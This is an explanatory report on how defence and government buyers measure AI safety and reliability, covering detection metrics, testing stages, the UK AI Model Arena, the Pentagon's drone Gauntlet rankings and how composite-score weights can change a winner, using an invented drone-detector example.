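# Measuring AI safety and reliability for defence and government buyers

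## What a government buyer has to decide, and the measures on offer

Defence ministries and civil government agencies buy AI systems to recognise objects in images, sort documents, steer vehicles and advise staff. The officials who approve these purchases usually did not build the system and cannot observe its safety directly, so they rely on indicators, which are numbers or ratings that stand for a hard-to-observe property. Most indicators are based on a measure, a quantity obtained by a defined test or count, such as the share of targets that a system detects. A buyer may set a threshold, the value of a measure that a system must reach before it passes or before the buyer pays the supplier.

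Armed forces have long bought engines, radars and missiles on such terms. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), notes that such hardware gives predictable outputs from the same inputs, and that engineers have refined the tests for it over decades. The behaviour of most current AI is harder to predict from a test. Such AI is built with machine learning, in which a model derives its rules from many examples instead of receiving them from a programmer.

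### A purchase in six phases

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases: assessing operational requirements, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting tenders, evaluating and selecting tenders, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the purchase. Each phase has at least one decision point, where an official may proceed, change course or stop. In a hypothetical case, an army brigade wants a drone whose camera system finds vehicles in video and marks them for an operator.

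When assessing requirements, the official has to decide whether the brigade needs AI at all, since more analysts or a better camera might be enough. The useful measures at this stage are how many of the vehicles in a sample of old footage the current analysts found and how long they took. Without that baseline, nobody can later judge whether the new system was an improvement.

The specification turns the need into terms that a supplier can sign. The official sets the operational design domain, which is the conditions in which the system must work, such as daylight and dusk, open country, and from 500 to 1,500 metres up. The official also sets thresholds for how many vehicles the system may miss and how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. Goussac and Boulanin urge states to publish expectations at this level of detail, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that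 suppliers can design for them from the start. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024), safety requirements should likewise be specific and measurable, and come with objective evidence that the system meets them. The ministry advises against using "as low as reasonably practicable", the legal standard for reducing risk, as such a measure, because it is a judgement that the user makes on the whole safety argument.

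When tenders go out, the official chooses whom to invite and what evidence to ask for. Suppliers will offer results from their own tests, perhaps in a model card, a standard document recording what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. A detection rate is most useful when the supplier states the test conditions, since 97% on clear summer footage is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a wet November. To compare bidders, the buyer then runs every system on the same footage, which no bidder has seen. The UK's AI Model Arena, which scores competing suppliers' models, serves this phase. Test results alone can't settle the choice between a system that finds more vehicles and one that costs less or raises fewer false alarms, because the official still has to judge how much a missed vehicle matters.

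When the system is delivered, the official decides whether to accept and pay for it or send it back. This decision relies on the measures in the contract, taken again on the delivered version with the brigade's operators using it. The official makes the same decision for every later software update. At review, the official compares performance in service with performance at acceptance. A fall may indicate drift, which is a loss of performance as the data, environment or adversary changes. The official may then order retraining, narrow the permitted conditions or retire the system.

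Goussac and Boulanin note that the phases of an AI purchase often overlap and repeat. As a result, a figure from an early phase may describe a version of the software that the supplier has since replaced. The Ministry of Defence uses its own seven-phase cycle, from pre-concept to disposal, with a formal approval at the end of each of the first three phases. It warns that running phases in parallel may add safety risk.

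### Safety, reliability, robustness and security

Reliability, robustness, security and safety often appear together in tenders, and a buyer needs a different test for each. Reliability is consistent performance under the conditions the designers had in mind. Robustness is performance under unusual, degraded or unexpected conditions, such as fog, a cracked lens or a lorry under netting. Security is resistance to people who try to interfere, for instance by painting a roof with a pattern that the model misreads. Safety concerns harm and depends on how the system is used. The Ministry of Defence, for example, asks whether a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

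A system can therefore be reliable and unsafe. Suppose the drone's detector consistently finds 99 of every 100 vehicles and puts the same red box around each. Nobody asked for software that tells an ambulance from an armoured carrier, so the detector is doing what its designers intended. It may be safe for an analyst mapping traffic, but if a crew starts to choose targets by the red box, the same software with the same hit rate endangers civilians.

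A system can also be unreliable without being unsafe. A detector that switches itself off whenever the picture is poor is unreliable, but harmless when used for traffic mapping. Whether such a failure is harmless depends on the use. *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), part of the Ministry of Defence's online ASEMS guidance for project teams, points out that for a defensive system, inaction under attack may itself be the hazard.

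Safety and security overlap but are not the same. The ministry's acquisition policy states that nobody can trust an insecure system to be safe, but acknowledges that the two objectives do not always align. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, has evaluators consider accidents, mistakes and misuse under safety, and weaknesses in contested cyberspace under security.

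### What a test count can yield

Most of the numbers suppliers quote for a detector come from a four-cell table. In the invented case, testers run the system on 1,000 video frames in which people have already marked the vehicles.

| | Vehicle in frame | No vehicle in frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| No alarm | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, or recall, is the share of vehicle frames that raised an alarm (180 out of 200, or 90%). The false alarm rate is the share of empty frames that raised one (40 out of 800, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that were correct (180 out of 220, or about 82%). Some people use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that were wrong, which here would be about 18%, so a contract should state the numerator and denominator of each rate.

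Precision depends heavily on how common vehicles are. On a quiet road where one frame in a hundred contains a vehicle, 10,000 frames would include 100 with vehicles and 9,900 without. At the same hit rate and false alarm rate, the operator would receive 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Precision would fall to 15%, and an operator who finds that about five alarms in six are false may well stop checking them. Overall accuracy, the share of all frames classified correctly, is an even worse guide. The system scores 94% in the test, but one that never raised an alarm would score 80% on the same frames and 99% on the quiet road.

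Many detectors also state a confidence with each alarm. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of alarms that prove right. Suppose the detector gave 100 of the 220 alarms a confidence of 95%, and 93 of them were right. It gave the other 120 a confidence of 80%, and 87 were right. The detector is nearly calibrated at 95% but overconfident at 80%, where only 72.5% of its alarms were right. This matters if the brigade tells its operators to double-check only the alarms below some confidence level. Lowering the system's alarm threshold normally raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so a requirement that covers only one of them is easy to meet.

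Mean time between failures suits faults that stop the equipment. If the brigade flies its drones for 500 hours and the detection computer crashes four times, the mean is 125 hours. If crashes occur at a constant rate, the chance of finishing a five-hour flight without one is e^(−5/125), or about 96%. Unless the contract defines a missed vehicle as a failure, a detector that runs for months without crashing could score well on this measure while overlooking half the vehicles beneath it.

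All of these figures are estimates from a limited sample. The smaller the sample, the further apart the confidence limits, which mark the range of true values that fit the result.

### Developmental and operational testing

Buyers gather such counts in two kinds of test. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of an expert committee's study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional division between them. Developmental testing, done during design and build, checks whether the system meets its technical specification and the contract. Engineers might, for example, run the drone's detector on labelled footage. In operational testing, typical users try the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, to find out whether it works for its mission. The brigade's own operators might fly the drone on an exercise against crews who are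 trying to hide.

The Air Force has kept developmental and operational testing separate for aircraft. A system goes back to the designers if it fails developmental testing and moves on to operational testing if it passes. If it fails operational testing, it returns to the developmental stage. Some time after fielding the system, the Air Force declares full operational capability, and testing ends.

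Machine learning fits this sequence poorly, partly because a model's behaviour depends on data. The Department of Defense notes that training the same model several times on the same examples can produce different models. Its manual therefore requires testers to examine the data as well. The test set must be independent, share no items with the training data, and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Testers must also withhold it from the developers.

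The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Outputs are unpredictable in practice, small changes in input can alter them, some models are complex and opaque, the number of parameters is very large, and the output depends in complicated ways on the training data. The department applies this reasoning to machine learning, and treats AI that follows rules written by people as ordinary software for testing purposes. Its main worry is that the five factors, together with rapid changes of configuration, weaken the inference from a particular test result to a general judgement on which an official could base a purchase.

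The remaining difficulty is that developers retrain models as conditions change, so no final test can certify a finished product. The National Academies committee considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and concludes that processes which served the Air Force well for 70 years fail when testers apply them to AI. The department still separates developmental from operational testing. It issued its operational testing manual and developmental testing guidebook within three months of each other, and both extend testing across the life of the system.

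### Safety targets before AI

Defence buyers set numerical safety targets long before they bought machine learning. The Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance lists the usual forms: the probability of death per operating hour, per year or over the equipment's lifetime, or the probability of losing the platform. Project teams put the target in the invitation to tender, and the supplier divides it among sub-systems. The guidance says that showing a system has met such a target is "not generally practicable", either during development or over a project's lifetime. The buyer uses the target to state the level of safety it expects, and the supplier uses it as a baseline for arguing that the system is safe.

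Military aviation shows how regulators set the figures. From 2011 the UK required that the combined probability of losing an aircraft or causing a death through technical failure stay below one in a million per flying hour. The Military Aviation Authority's *Transitional Arrangements for RA 1230* (2024) says the regulator dropped that rule in November 2024 because one figure did not suit every type of aircraft and the systems on board were no longer independent of each other. Targets now apply to each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft or kill someone. The reasoning comes from civil aviation, where technical causes historically led to about one crash in ten million flying hours. Dividing that rate among roughly 100 such conditions on a large airliner gives one in a billion per flying hour for each. For certified drones of up to 5,670 kg, the Military Aviation Authority's *Design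 Safety Targets* allow between one in ten million and one in a million.

The authority uses these figures only for parts whose failures follow a probability. It holds that nobody can predict a failure probability for software, and buyers instead set qualitative software targets based on good design practice. The brigade's drone would therefore come with a failure probability for its motors but not for its detector, which is the reason the brigade is buying the drone. The detector's hit rate is no substitute, because it measures how often the detector found its targets in one set of footage, not deaths per flying hour.

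*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) tries to put classifier accuracy and safety engineers' failure rates on one scale. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the most lenient numerical level that Lohn lists for aviation, it can misread only one image in 36 million, an accuracy of 99.999997%. The best image classifiers of 2020 named the right object first in fewer than 90% of cases on the standard test. The comparison is harsh because it treats every misread image as a failure of the whole system. Lohn grants that the goal may be unfair, and that engineers can build a dependable system from weaker parts by adding redundancy or a human who can step in. Classifiers have also improved since 2020. Even so, a detection rate that sounds excellent may be far from what safety engineers mean by a low failure rate.

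Lohn, then at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, raised the problem at a measurement workshop at Stanford in October 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises his talk as saying that metrics and evaluations did not yet exist "in sufficiently mature forms" to make it easy to license AI for defence. Defence purchases carry stricter safety requirements than commercial ones, adversaries look for weaknesses, and systems meet situations that nobody foresaw. Lohn suggested licensing AI somewhat as states license people, but left open which tasks would need separate licences and how much a system could learn before it needed a new one. Official policy still partly reflects his view that evaluations are immature. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, because it is the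 most mature area for testing, and leaves out generative AI until procedures for it mature.

Governments are already buying AI systems, and people disagree about how they should use the available measures. One view is that they should rank competing suppliers by common scores, so that officials can compare bids on the same basis. US defence testers tie their measures to the mission and repeat them at each stage, because they think a component's score means little apart from the job it serves. Risk managers often prefer to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its impact, so that they can compare different dangers on a single scale. UK defence policy on AI, JSP 936, treats measurements as evidence within an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Critics object that these kinds of measures do not suit general-purpose models, such as large language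 models, which suppliers sell for many uses. Others want to field systems sooner and with less independent testing, arguing that delay also causes deaths and that use exposes faults that tests miss.

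## Scores that rank competing suppliers

Written bids are hard to compare because each supplier chooses its own test conditions, and some offer only a video of a successful flight. Supporters of common scores therefore want the buyer to put every system through the same test and rank the results.

Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, makes this case on behalf of Advai, the British company that built the UK's main scheme of this kind. Fawcett complains that AI companies pitch to government with polished demonstrations and little evidence. Officials then check the pitches by asking experts to review one system at a time, or by paying for long pilots that may still be inconclusive.

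Testing two suppliers on the same examples also takes less data to tell them apart, because neither can get an easier set than the other. Suppose two detectors see the same 200 frames, each containing a vehicle. The first finds 180 vehicles and the second finds 170, including 165 that both find. They differ on only 20 frames, where the first is right 15 times and the second 5 times. If the detectors were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If the buyer had tested them on two different sets of 200 frames, the same scores of 90% and 85% would be weaker evidence of a difference, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

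A ranking can also be right even if the scores behind it are inaccurate. If the test footage is clearer than real conditions, every supplier's hit rate will be too high, but their order may still be right. The order will be wrong if fog lowers the leader's hit rate enough to put it behind a rival, so a good ranking test includes fog.

### How the AI Model Arena works

The Arena grew out of a Royal Navy trial. According to *Launching the AI Model Arena*, a UK Ministry of Defence news release of November 2025, the navy ran the ministry's first independent side-by-side test of AI models from several suppliers. It did so with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that tackles public sector data problems. The Defence AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, then developed a platform for industry in general with Advai and the National Security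 Strategic Investment Fund. The platform went live in March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

A test begins with a use case, a task that some part of defence needs done, such as detecting objects in images or retrieving information. Advai works with the customer to design tests that produce the evidence needed for a purchase. DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) reported that the data are either open-source or come from the ministry.

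Suppliers submit trained models through a common application programming interface, which requires every model to take the same inputs and answer in the same form. The platform can therefore run identical tests on all the models automatically. The ministry expects to assess up to 100 models at once.

The ministry lists four categories of result: performance, reliability, robustness and security. Fawcett lists only the last three and uses them in their usual senses. Neither defines performance, which presumably means how well a model does the task. For the brigade's drone, performance might be the hit rate and false alarm rate on ordinary footage, and reliability how steady those rates stay from one flight to the next. Robustness might be how much worse the rates get in fog, and security how much worse they get under deliberate deception.

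The four scores are relevant to safety, since a detector that fails in fog may cause an accident, but none of them measures safety or harm directly. A detector that marks ambulances as well as armoured carriers could score well on all four.

The results go to a secure dashboard with live leaderboards. Suppliers get feedback they can use to improve their models, and fewer remain in the competition after each phase. The ministry passes the best models to innovation schemes such as the Defence Tech Scaler, where procurement teams investigate them further. The models then undergo more comprehensive testing before anyone deploys them.

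Officials use an Arena score to decide which models to look at more closely, not to clear a model for use. Ranking a good model too low can therefore be a worse error than ranking a weak one too high. Later tests may catch the weak model, but officials may never look at the good one again unless its supplier uses the feedback to return with a better version.

The ministry goes further in the same release, claiming that the Arena will give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. This is hard to reconcile with its plan to test the surviving models more thoroughly later, which would be redundant if a quick automated test gave the same insight. The claim is more plausible if it applies only to sorting a large field of models.

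Fawcett says up to 20 times more models can be tested in half the time, for less than the cost of a traditional pilot. Advai has an interest in these figures, and Fawcett doesn't break them down. Some saving is still plausible, because testing another model costs little once the test runs automatically.

Fawcett also objects to calling the Arena a benchmark. Traditional benchmarks use narrow, fixed datasets, and suppliers can train models to do well on a known test. The Arena is meant to vary the inputs, degrade the data and simulate an adversary's attempts to deceive the model. How much it improves on a benchmark depends on how realistic those scenarios are and whether suppliers can predict them.

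### The computer vision competition

The clearest public example of an Arena competition opened in September 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* requests computer vision software for land drones that would operate in an AI-enabled swarm. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce sponsors the competition, and Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the tender on a site that tracks public contracts, gives its value as £2.5 million.

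The competition has three stages. In the first, from 16 September to 11 October, suppliers entered models for a military object detection task. In the second, from 14 to 30 October, suppliers who got through worked with military users on data that became steadily more representative of the real task. The ministry planned to start its evaluations when this stage ended. In the third, due in early 2027, the chosen suppliers will develop models rapidly and show that they are suited to continued joint work. The ministry also promised feedback from live exercises.

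This order keeps the first stage cheap because many suppliers can take an automated test, and only a few then need soldiers' time. It also means that suppliers reach the more representative data based on their results on the least representative data. A model that does badly on the first dataset is eliminated early, even if it would have done well in an exercise.

The ministry had announced no results by early December 2026, so it is too soon to say whether the suppliers that led the first stage also had the models that worked best with users.

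The ministry still uses written proposals. It said in its notice that it would judge suppliers on how their models perform "rather than on written proposals alone". Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that, in the same month, the ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform with more than five million labelled battlefield frames. That call is separate from the Arena competition, and a common test would have been little use for it because the companies were describing work they had not yet done.

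### A score that led straight to orders

The United States has already used a common test to decide large purchases. The Drone Dominance Program is a $1 billion Pentagon plan to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. Each of its four phases starts with a competition called a Gauntlet and ends when the winners have delivered their drones. Hundreds of companies applied for the first Gauntlet. Officials chose 25 from their written applications, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, and those teams then flew roughly 800 sorties over two weeks in February and March 2026.

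Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that soldiers, rather than the suppliers' own pilots, flew the drones after two hours of training on each system. They attacked fixed targets either in open country at up to 6.6 miles or in a built-up area at up to 1.2 miles. The organisers combined four inputs into a score from 0 to 100: results in each of the two missions, the soldiers' ratings, and an estimate of how many drones the supplier could produce. The top 11 suppliers qualified for orders, subject to compliance checks.

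| Place | Supplier | Score | Drones ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skycutter | 99.3 | up to 2,500 |
| 2 | Neros | 87.5 | 2,400 |
| 3 | Napatree | 80.3 | not announced |
| 4 | ModalAI | 77.7 | 2,240 |
| 5 | Auterion | 77.0 | 2,160 |
| 6 | Ukrainian Defense Drones | 72.9 | 2,000 |
| 7 | Griffon Aerospace | 72.0 | 1,920 |
| 8 | Nokturnal AI | 70.3 | 1,840 |
| 9 | Halo Aeronautics | 70.2 | not announced |
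| 10 | Ascent AeroSystems | 70.1 | 1,600 |
| 11 | Farage Precision | 70.0 | not announced |

The winner, Skycutter, shows how a common test can help a little-known company. The small London firm entered a drone that it made with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall and that is steered through a fibre-optic cable. Its co-founder told the BBC that the company might have to move to the United States because the Pentagon had shown more interest than the British ministry had.

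The Pentagon planned to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones after this round, an average of $5,000 each. The sizes of the listed orders follow a supplier's rank more closely than its score. Skycutter scored 11.8 points more than Neros, but its order was at most 100 drones larger. Nokturnal AI scored only 0.2 points more than Ascent, two places below it, and its order was 240 drones larger, a difference of about $1.2 million at the average price. The eight listed orders total only 16,660 drones, so this pattern may not hold for the full 30,000. The scores were published without a margin of error, and a change in the wind or a different soldier at the controls might have reversed a gap as small as 0.2 points.

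DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* reports that the organisers called the leaderboard a snapshot of how the invited suppliers had performed in missions that soldiers designed, and wrote on the programme's website that it was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry". They also acknowledged that the comparisons were not always like for like, since a fixed-wing drone and a quadcopter behave differently inside a building. A powerful drone that is difficult to fly could score below a simpler one. That is reasonable if the army needs drones that soldiers can use after two hours of training, but the score is then weaker evidence of how the drone would perform with an expert pilot.

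The Gauntlet ranked weapons on usefulness and supply. AI safety was not among the published criteria, although several of the competing companies sell drones with automatic guidance. Neros, for instance, says its later Archer AI can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. A soldier's attack on a fixed target shows whether the drone hit it, but none of the published inputs measures how often the guidance would lock on to the wrong object, or what the drone would do if a civilian walked into view. A high rank is therefore no evidence that the AI in a weapon is safe.

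### What changed in the second round

The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the late summer of 2026. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models from 19 companies. The operators also had more preparation, with four days of training, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*.

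In the most important change, the organisers replaced the single leaderboard with one for long-range "deep strike" and another for close-quarters battle. Perennial Autonomy won the first and Neros the second. XTEND Reality, which had missed the first round's leaderboard, came third in close quarters. Skycutter, which had won by a wide margin in March, came fourth in deep strike and did not place in close quarters. Its fall might reflect better rivals, different missions or a change in its drone, and the ranks alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

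The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones after this round, again in proportion to rank. It ordered 14,000 from Neros, which had also come third in deep strike, and 8,000 from Perennial, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). Another round, for drones that drop bombs, was due to begin in October, and the third Gauntlet was expected in spring 2027.

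Supporters of competitive testing can cite the increase in the drones' range. Only 24% of drones reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 km. Selection may explain part of the gain, because the second figure covers only the drones entered for long range. Still, large orders every six months gave suppliers a strong reason to fix the problems found in the first test.

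The estimate of production capacity has a weaker record so far. It was meant to favour suppliers who could deliver, but by August 2026 parts shortages were delaying deliveries from first-round winners (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Even a supplier whose own factory is ready may have to wait for the makers of its motors and radios.

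### A leaderboard with no sale attached

A common test does not have to lead to a purchase. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched the AI Technology Evaluation. Suppliers send their models to NIST, which runs them in a closed environment on datasets the suppliers never see, so that no one can train a model on the answers. NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

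NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty. Buyers could then see whether a gap like the one between Nokturnal AI and Ascent is larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

The programme is at an early stage. It began with three tests and results from a single model, and will grow over four phases at a pace that depends on capacity and interest. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests, with enough security to handle sensitive but unclassified operational data. A defence agency could then contribute its own footage and have the leading models measured without building a test itself. NIST warns buyers not to expect similar scores on new data or tasks, and does not endorse any product it tests.

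### How weights change the winner

The first Gauntlet produced a composite score, one number formed by weighting and adding several measures. The weights matter as much as the measurements. Suppose two suppliers receive these scores in the Arena's four categories:

| | Performance | Reliability | Robustness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 90 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Supplier B | 80 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

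If each category counts for a quarter, B wins by 75 to 72.5. If performance has a weight of 0.55 and each of the others 0.15, A's score is 0.55 × 90 + 0.15 × (80 + 50 + 70), or 79.5. B's is 77, so A wins even though neither product has changed. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, the suppliers tie when performance has a weight of 0.40, and A wins at any higher weight.

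An official can check whether the weights are sensible by working out how many points of one score the buyer would give up for a point of another. With equal weights, the buyer would give up one point of robustness for one point of performance. With the second set, it would give up almost four (0.55 ÷ 0.15). A brigade that flies mostly in clear weather might accept that, but one that expects fog and smoke would probably refuse. This is a military judgement, and the drone's operators are better placed to make it than the testers.

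The choice of scale can also change the ranking. Many rankings rescale each category so that the best entrant gets 100 and the worst gets 0. With only A and B in the contest, A would get 100 for performance and reliability and 0 for robustness, while B would get the reverse. They tie on security, so A wins if the categories have equal weights. If a weak third supplier enters with scores of 40, 30, 45 and 60, A's rescaled scores become 100, 100, 17 and 100, and B's become 80, 90, 100 and 100. B now wins by 92.5 to about 79, only because a supplier that nobody would choose entered the contest. Scoring against fixed standards avoids this problem.

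The main objection to a composite score is that it hides a weak category. An official who sees only A's winning total of 79.5 cannot tell that its robustness score is 50. The total can also hide a strength. In the first Gauntlet, the Ukrainian company General Cherry came seventh in long-distance strike, and at least five other firms placed in the top nine for urban strike, but none of them made the combined leaderboard. An army that wanted a drone only for fighting in towns would have learned more from the urban ranking. The second round largely solved this problem by giving each of the two missions its own leaderboard, though each leaderboard still combines several factors into one ranking.

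### Minimum thresholds

The usual remedy for a hidden weakness is to set a minimum score in each category and rank only the suppliers who meet every minimum. If the brigade requires at least 60 in every category, supplier A is excluded, however much weight performance carries. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them offers less protection. It penalises a low score more heavily than adding does, but with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.15, A would still win by about 78 to 77.

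Thresholds also have drawbacks. A threshold of 60 excludes a supplier that scores 59 but not one that scores 60, although the difference may be luck. If the robustness score is the share of 200 foggy frames that a model classifies correctly, a result of 58% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the model's true rate could well be above 60%. The buyer can test borderline models on more frames before excluding them. It also has to justify the figure of 60, ideally by what the mission can tolerate rather than by what the current entrants achieve. Thresholds protect only against weaknesses that someone has measured, so four minimum scores would still not amount to a safety requirement.

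The Gauntlet already combines a ranking with pass-or-fail conditions. In the second round, suppliers could be disqualified for delivering their test drones late or incomplete. Orders from the first round's winners depended on compliance checks, according to DroneLife (2026). These conditions cover logistics and the supply chain, but the organisers have published no equivalent minimum for how the AI behaves.

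### What the Arena keeps private

The ministry has published the Arena's four categories and promised to apply the same criteria to all suppliers. It says the criteria draw on defence requirements such as JSP 936, its policy on AI. It has not published the weights, any minimum thresholds, the test data or the leaderboards. It also has not made clear whether the Arena combines the four results into one score or leaves officials to weigh them. For the computer vision competition, the ministry explained the first-stage dataset and evaluation approach in an online session for suppliers, and offered the recording on request.

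The ministry has a stronger case for keeping the test data secret than for keeping the scoring weights secret. If it published the test data, suppliers could train on it, and an adversary could learn which conditions cause the models Britain buys to fail. Publishing the scoring weights would not reveal the test answers. It would show suppliers what the ministry values and let outsiders ask whether a winner ranked first because of a better model or because of the formula. The drawback is that suppliers would concentrate on whatever carries the most weight, which helps the ministry only if the weights match its needs.

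Di Cooke accepts the case for the Arena in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Cooke wants the ministry to make the pilot permanent, with protected funding, more use cases and secure facilities for classified tests. A published schedule of competitions would let suppliers prepare for them. Demand for quick testing is likely to grow, because in April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award.

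Cooke also recommends published minimums, which would specify how much assurance a system needs at each of the ministry's five levels of risk rather than a score such as 60 for robustness. Suppliers and independent assessors would then know the standard in advance. A supplier could lead an Arena table and still fall short of the minimum for a high-risk use.

Cooke's proposal for using scores after the sale would change the Arena most. There is not yet a defined way to use Arena results when monitoring systems in service, and Cooke suggests recording them in the system's model card and risk assessment as a baseline. If the brigade's detector scored 75 for robustness before purchase and later performed well below that level in service, the drop would trigger a new evaluation. To make this possible, the ministry would have to keep the test and its data, and record which version of the model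 was tested.

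## Test measures tied to a mission at each stage: the US defence approach

US defence testers start with a mission, work out what the system has to do for that mission to succeed, and then choose measures to match. In the AI Model Arena, by contrast, every supplier takes the same test, and officials decide afterwards what the scores mean for a particular unit.

The Department of Defense's developmental testing guidebook shows why test measures should be tied to the mission, using a hypothetical chemical detector that samples the air and uses machine learning to recognise an attack. If the contract rewards the supplier only for detecting attacks, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the false alarm rate will tend to rise, possibly until the detector is useless. If the detector takes a sample every five minutes, or 288 a day, a false alarm rate of 5% would send soldiers for their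 gas masks about 14 times a day, even though the detector met its specification.

Adding false alarms to the specification only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide how many false alarms one extra detection is worth. Developers often leave this to a standard formula such as the F1 score, which gives equal weight to the hit rate and precision. The brigade's vehicle detector, with a hit rate of 90% and a precision of 82%, has an F1 score of about 86%. A detector with a hit rate of 82% and a precision of 90% would have the same F1 score but miss nearly twice as many vehicles.

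The department holds that a model trained to maximise a generic measure will almost never be the best for an operation. Developers usually cannot say which errors a mission can tolerate. Under the guidebook, testers should therefore find out what the developers are maximising and what the contract rewards, and warn the programme manager of any mismatch.

Another reason to repeat the measurements is that conditions change after laboratory testing. A model that did well on a laboratory server later has to run on a drone's small computer, while a tired operator watches the screen and drivers on the ground try to hide. Each of these changes can lower the hit rate or make the same hit rate less useful. The laboratory score cannot show by how much, because the laboratory test included none of these changes.

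Under this approach, officials can't directly compare figures from two programmes with different missions, and a small supplier may face a new set of tests for each customer. The approach also depends on an accurate description of the mission. If the brigade later uses its drone to look for flood survivors, measures chosen for finding armoured vehicles will be of little help.

### Four levels of testing

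The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) divides AI testing into four levels: the model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. It announced a framework for each in May 2024. CDAO's resources page subtitles the frameworks "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy", which suggests they are planning guides rather than lists of pass marks. The Defense Department's guidebook and operational testing manual contain measures that fit each level.

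At the model level, testers run the software by itself on stored data. They usually measure accuracy, precision, recall and robustness. To measure robustness, they alter each input slightly and compare the outputs. For example, they might brighten a video frame by a few per cent and check whether the detector still marks a lorry in it.

Systems integration testing combines the model with its sensors, computers and other software. Engineers often compress a model to fit a smaller computer, and the manual tells testers to consider whether this has changed the model's behaviour. For the drone, useful measures would be the change in hit rate after compression and the delay between a vehicle coming into view and the alarm reaching the operator.

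Human-systems testing adds the operator, and the Department of Defense's measures for it include response time, workload and how often the system performs unintended tasks. The department also has testers assess how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits with its operators. This gap is serious for a system that only gives advice, because the advice has no effect until someone acts on it.

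For operational testing, the manual uses the same four headings the department applies to conventional equipment. Effectiveness measures whether the unit achieves the mission, and suitability measures whether the unit can use the system in the field and keep it working. Survivability measures whether the system withstands attack, and lethality applies to weapons.

A system that acts without an operator needs further tests. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers these separately and calls for repeated evaluation as a system's capabilities grow. In the department's terms, autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is one way of enabling the machine to do it.

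### One detector from mission to field

The example of the brigade's drone, in which all the figures are invented, shows how the levels connect. Testers use a measure of effectiveness to record how far the mission succeeded, and a measure of performance to record how well the system did a job that the mission depends on.

The brigade needs enough warning of vehicles approaching a river crossing to respond. The measure of effectiveness is the share of vehicles entering the area that operators correctly report within two minutes. Analysts without the AI aid managed 60%. The commander needs 80%, so that is the threshold.

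The team then works out what share of vehicles the detector must flag. Suppose operators confirm in time 90% of the vehicles it flags, and spot 30% of the others unaided. If the detector flags a share *p* of all vehicles, operators will report 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) of them. For this to reach 0.8, *p* must be at least 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. The brigade asks for 85% to leave a small margin.

This measure of performance counts vehicles, whereas most laboratory tests count frames. A detector that marks a lorry in only half the frames it appears in may still alert the operator to every lorry. Another may score 90% on frames but miss every vehicle under netting, a tenth of the total.

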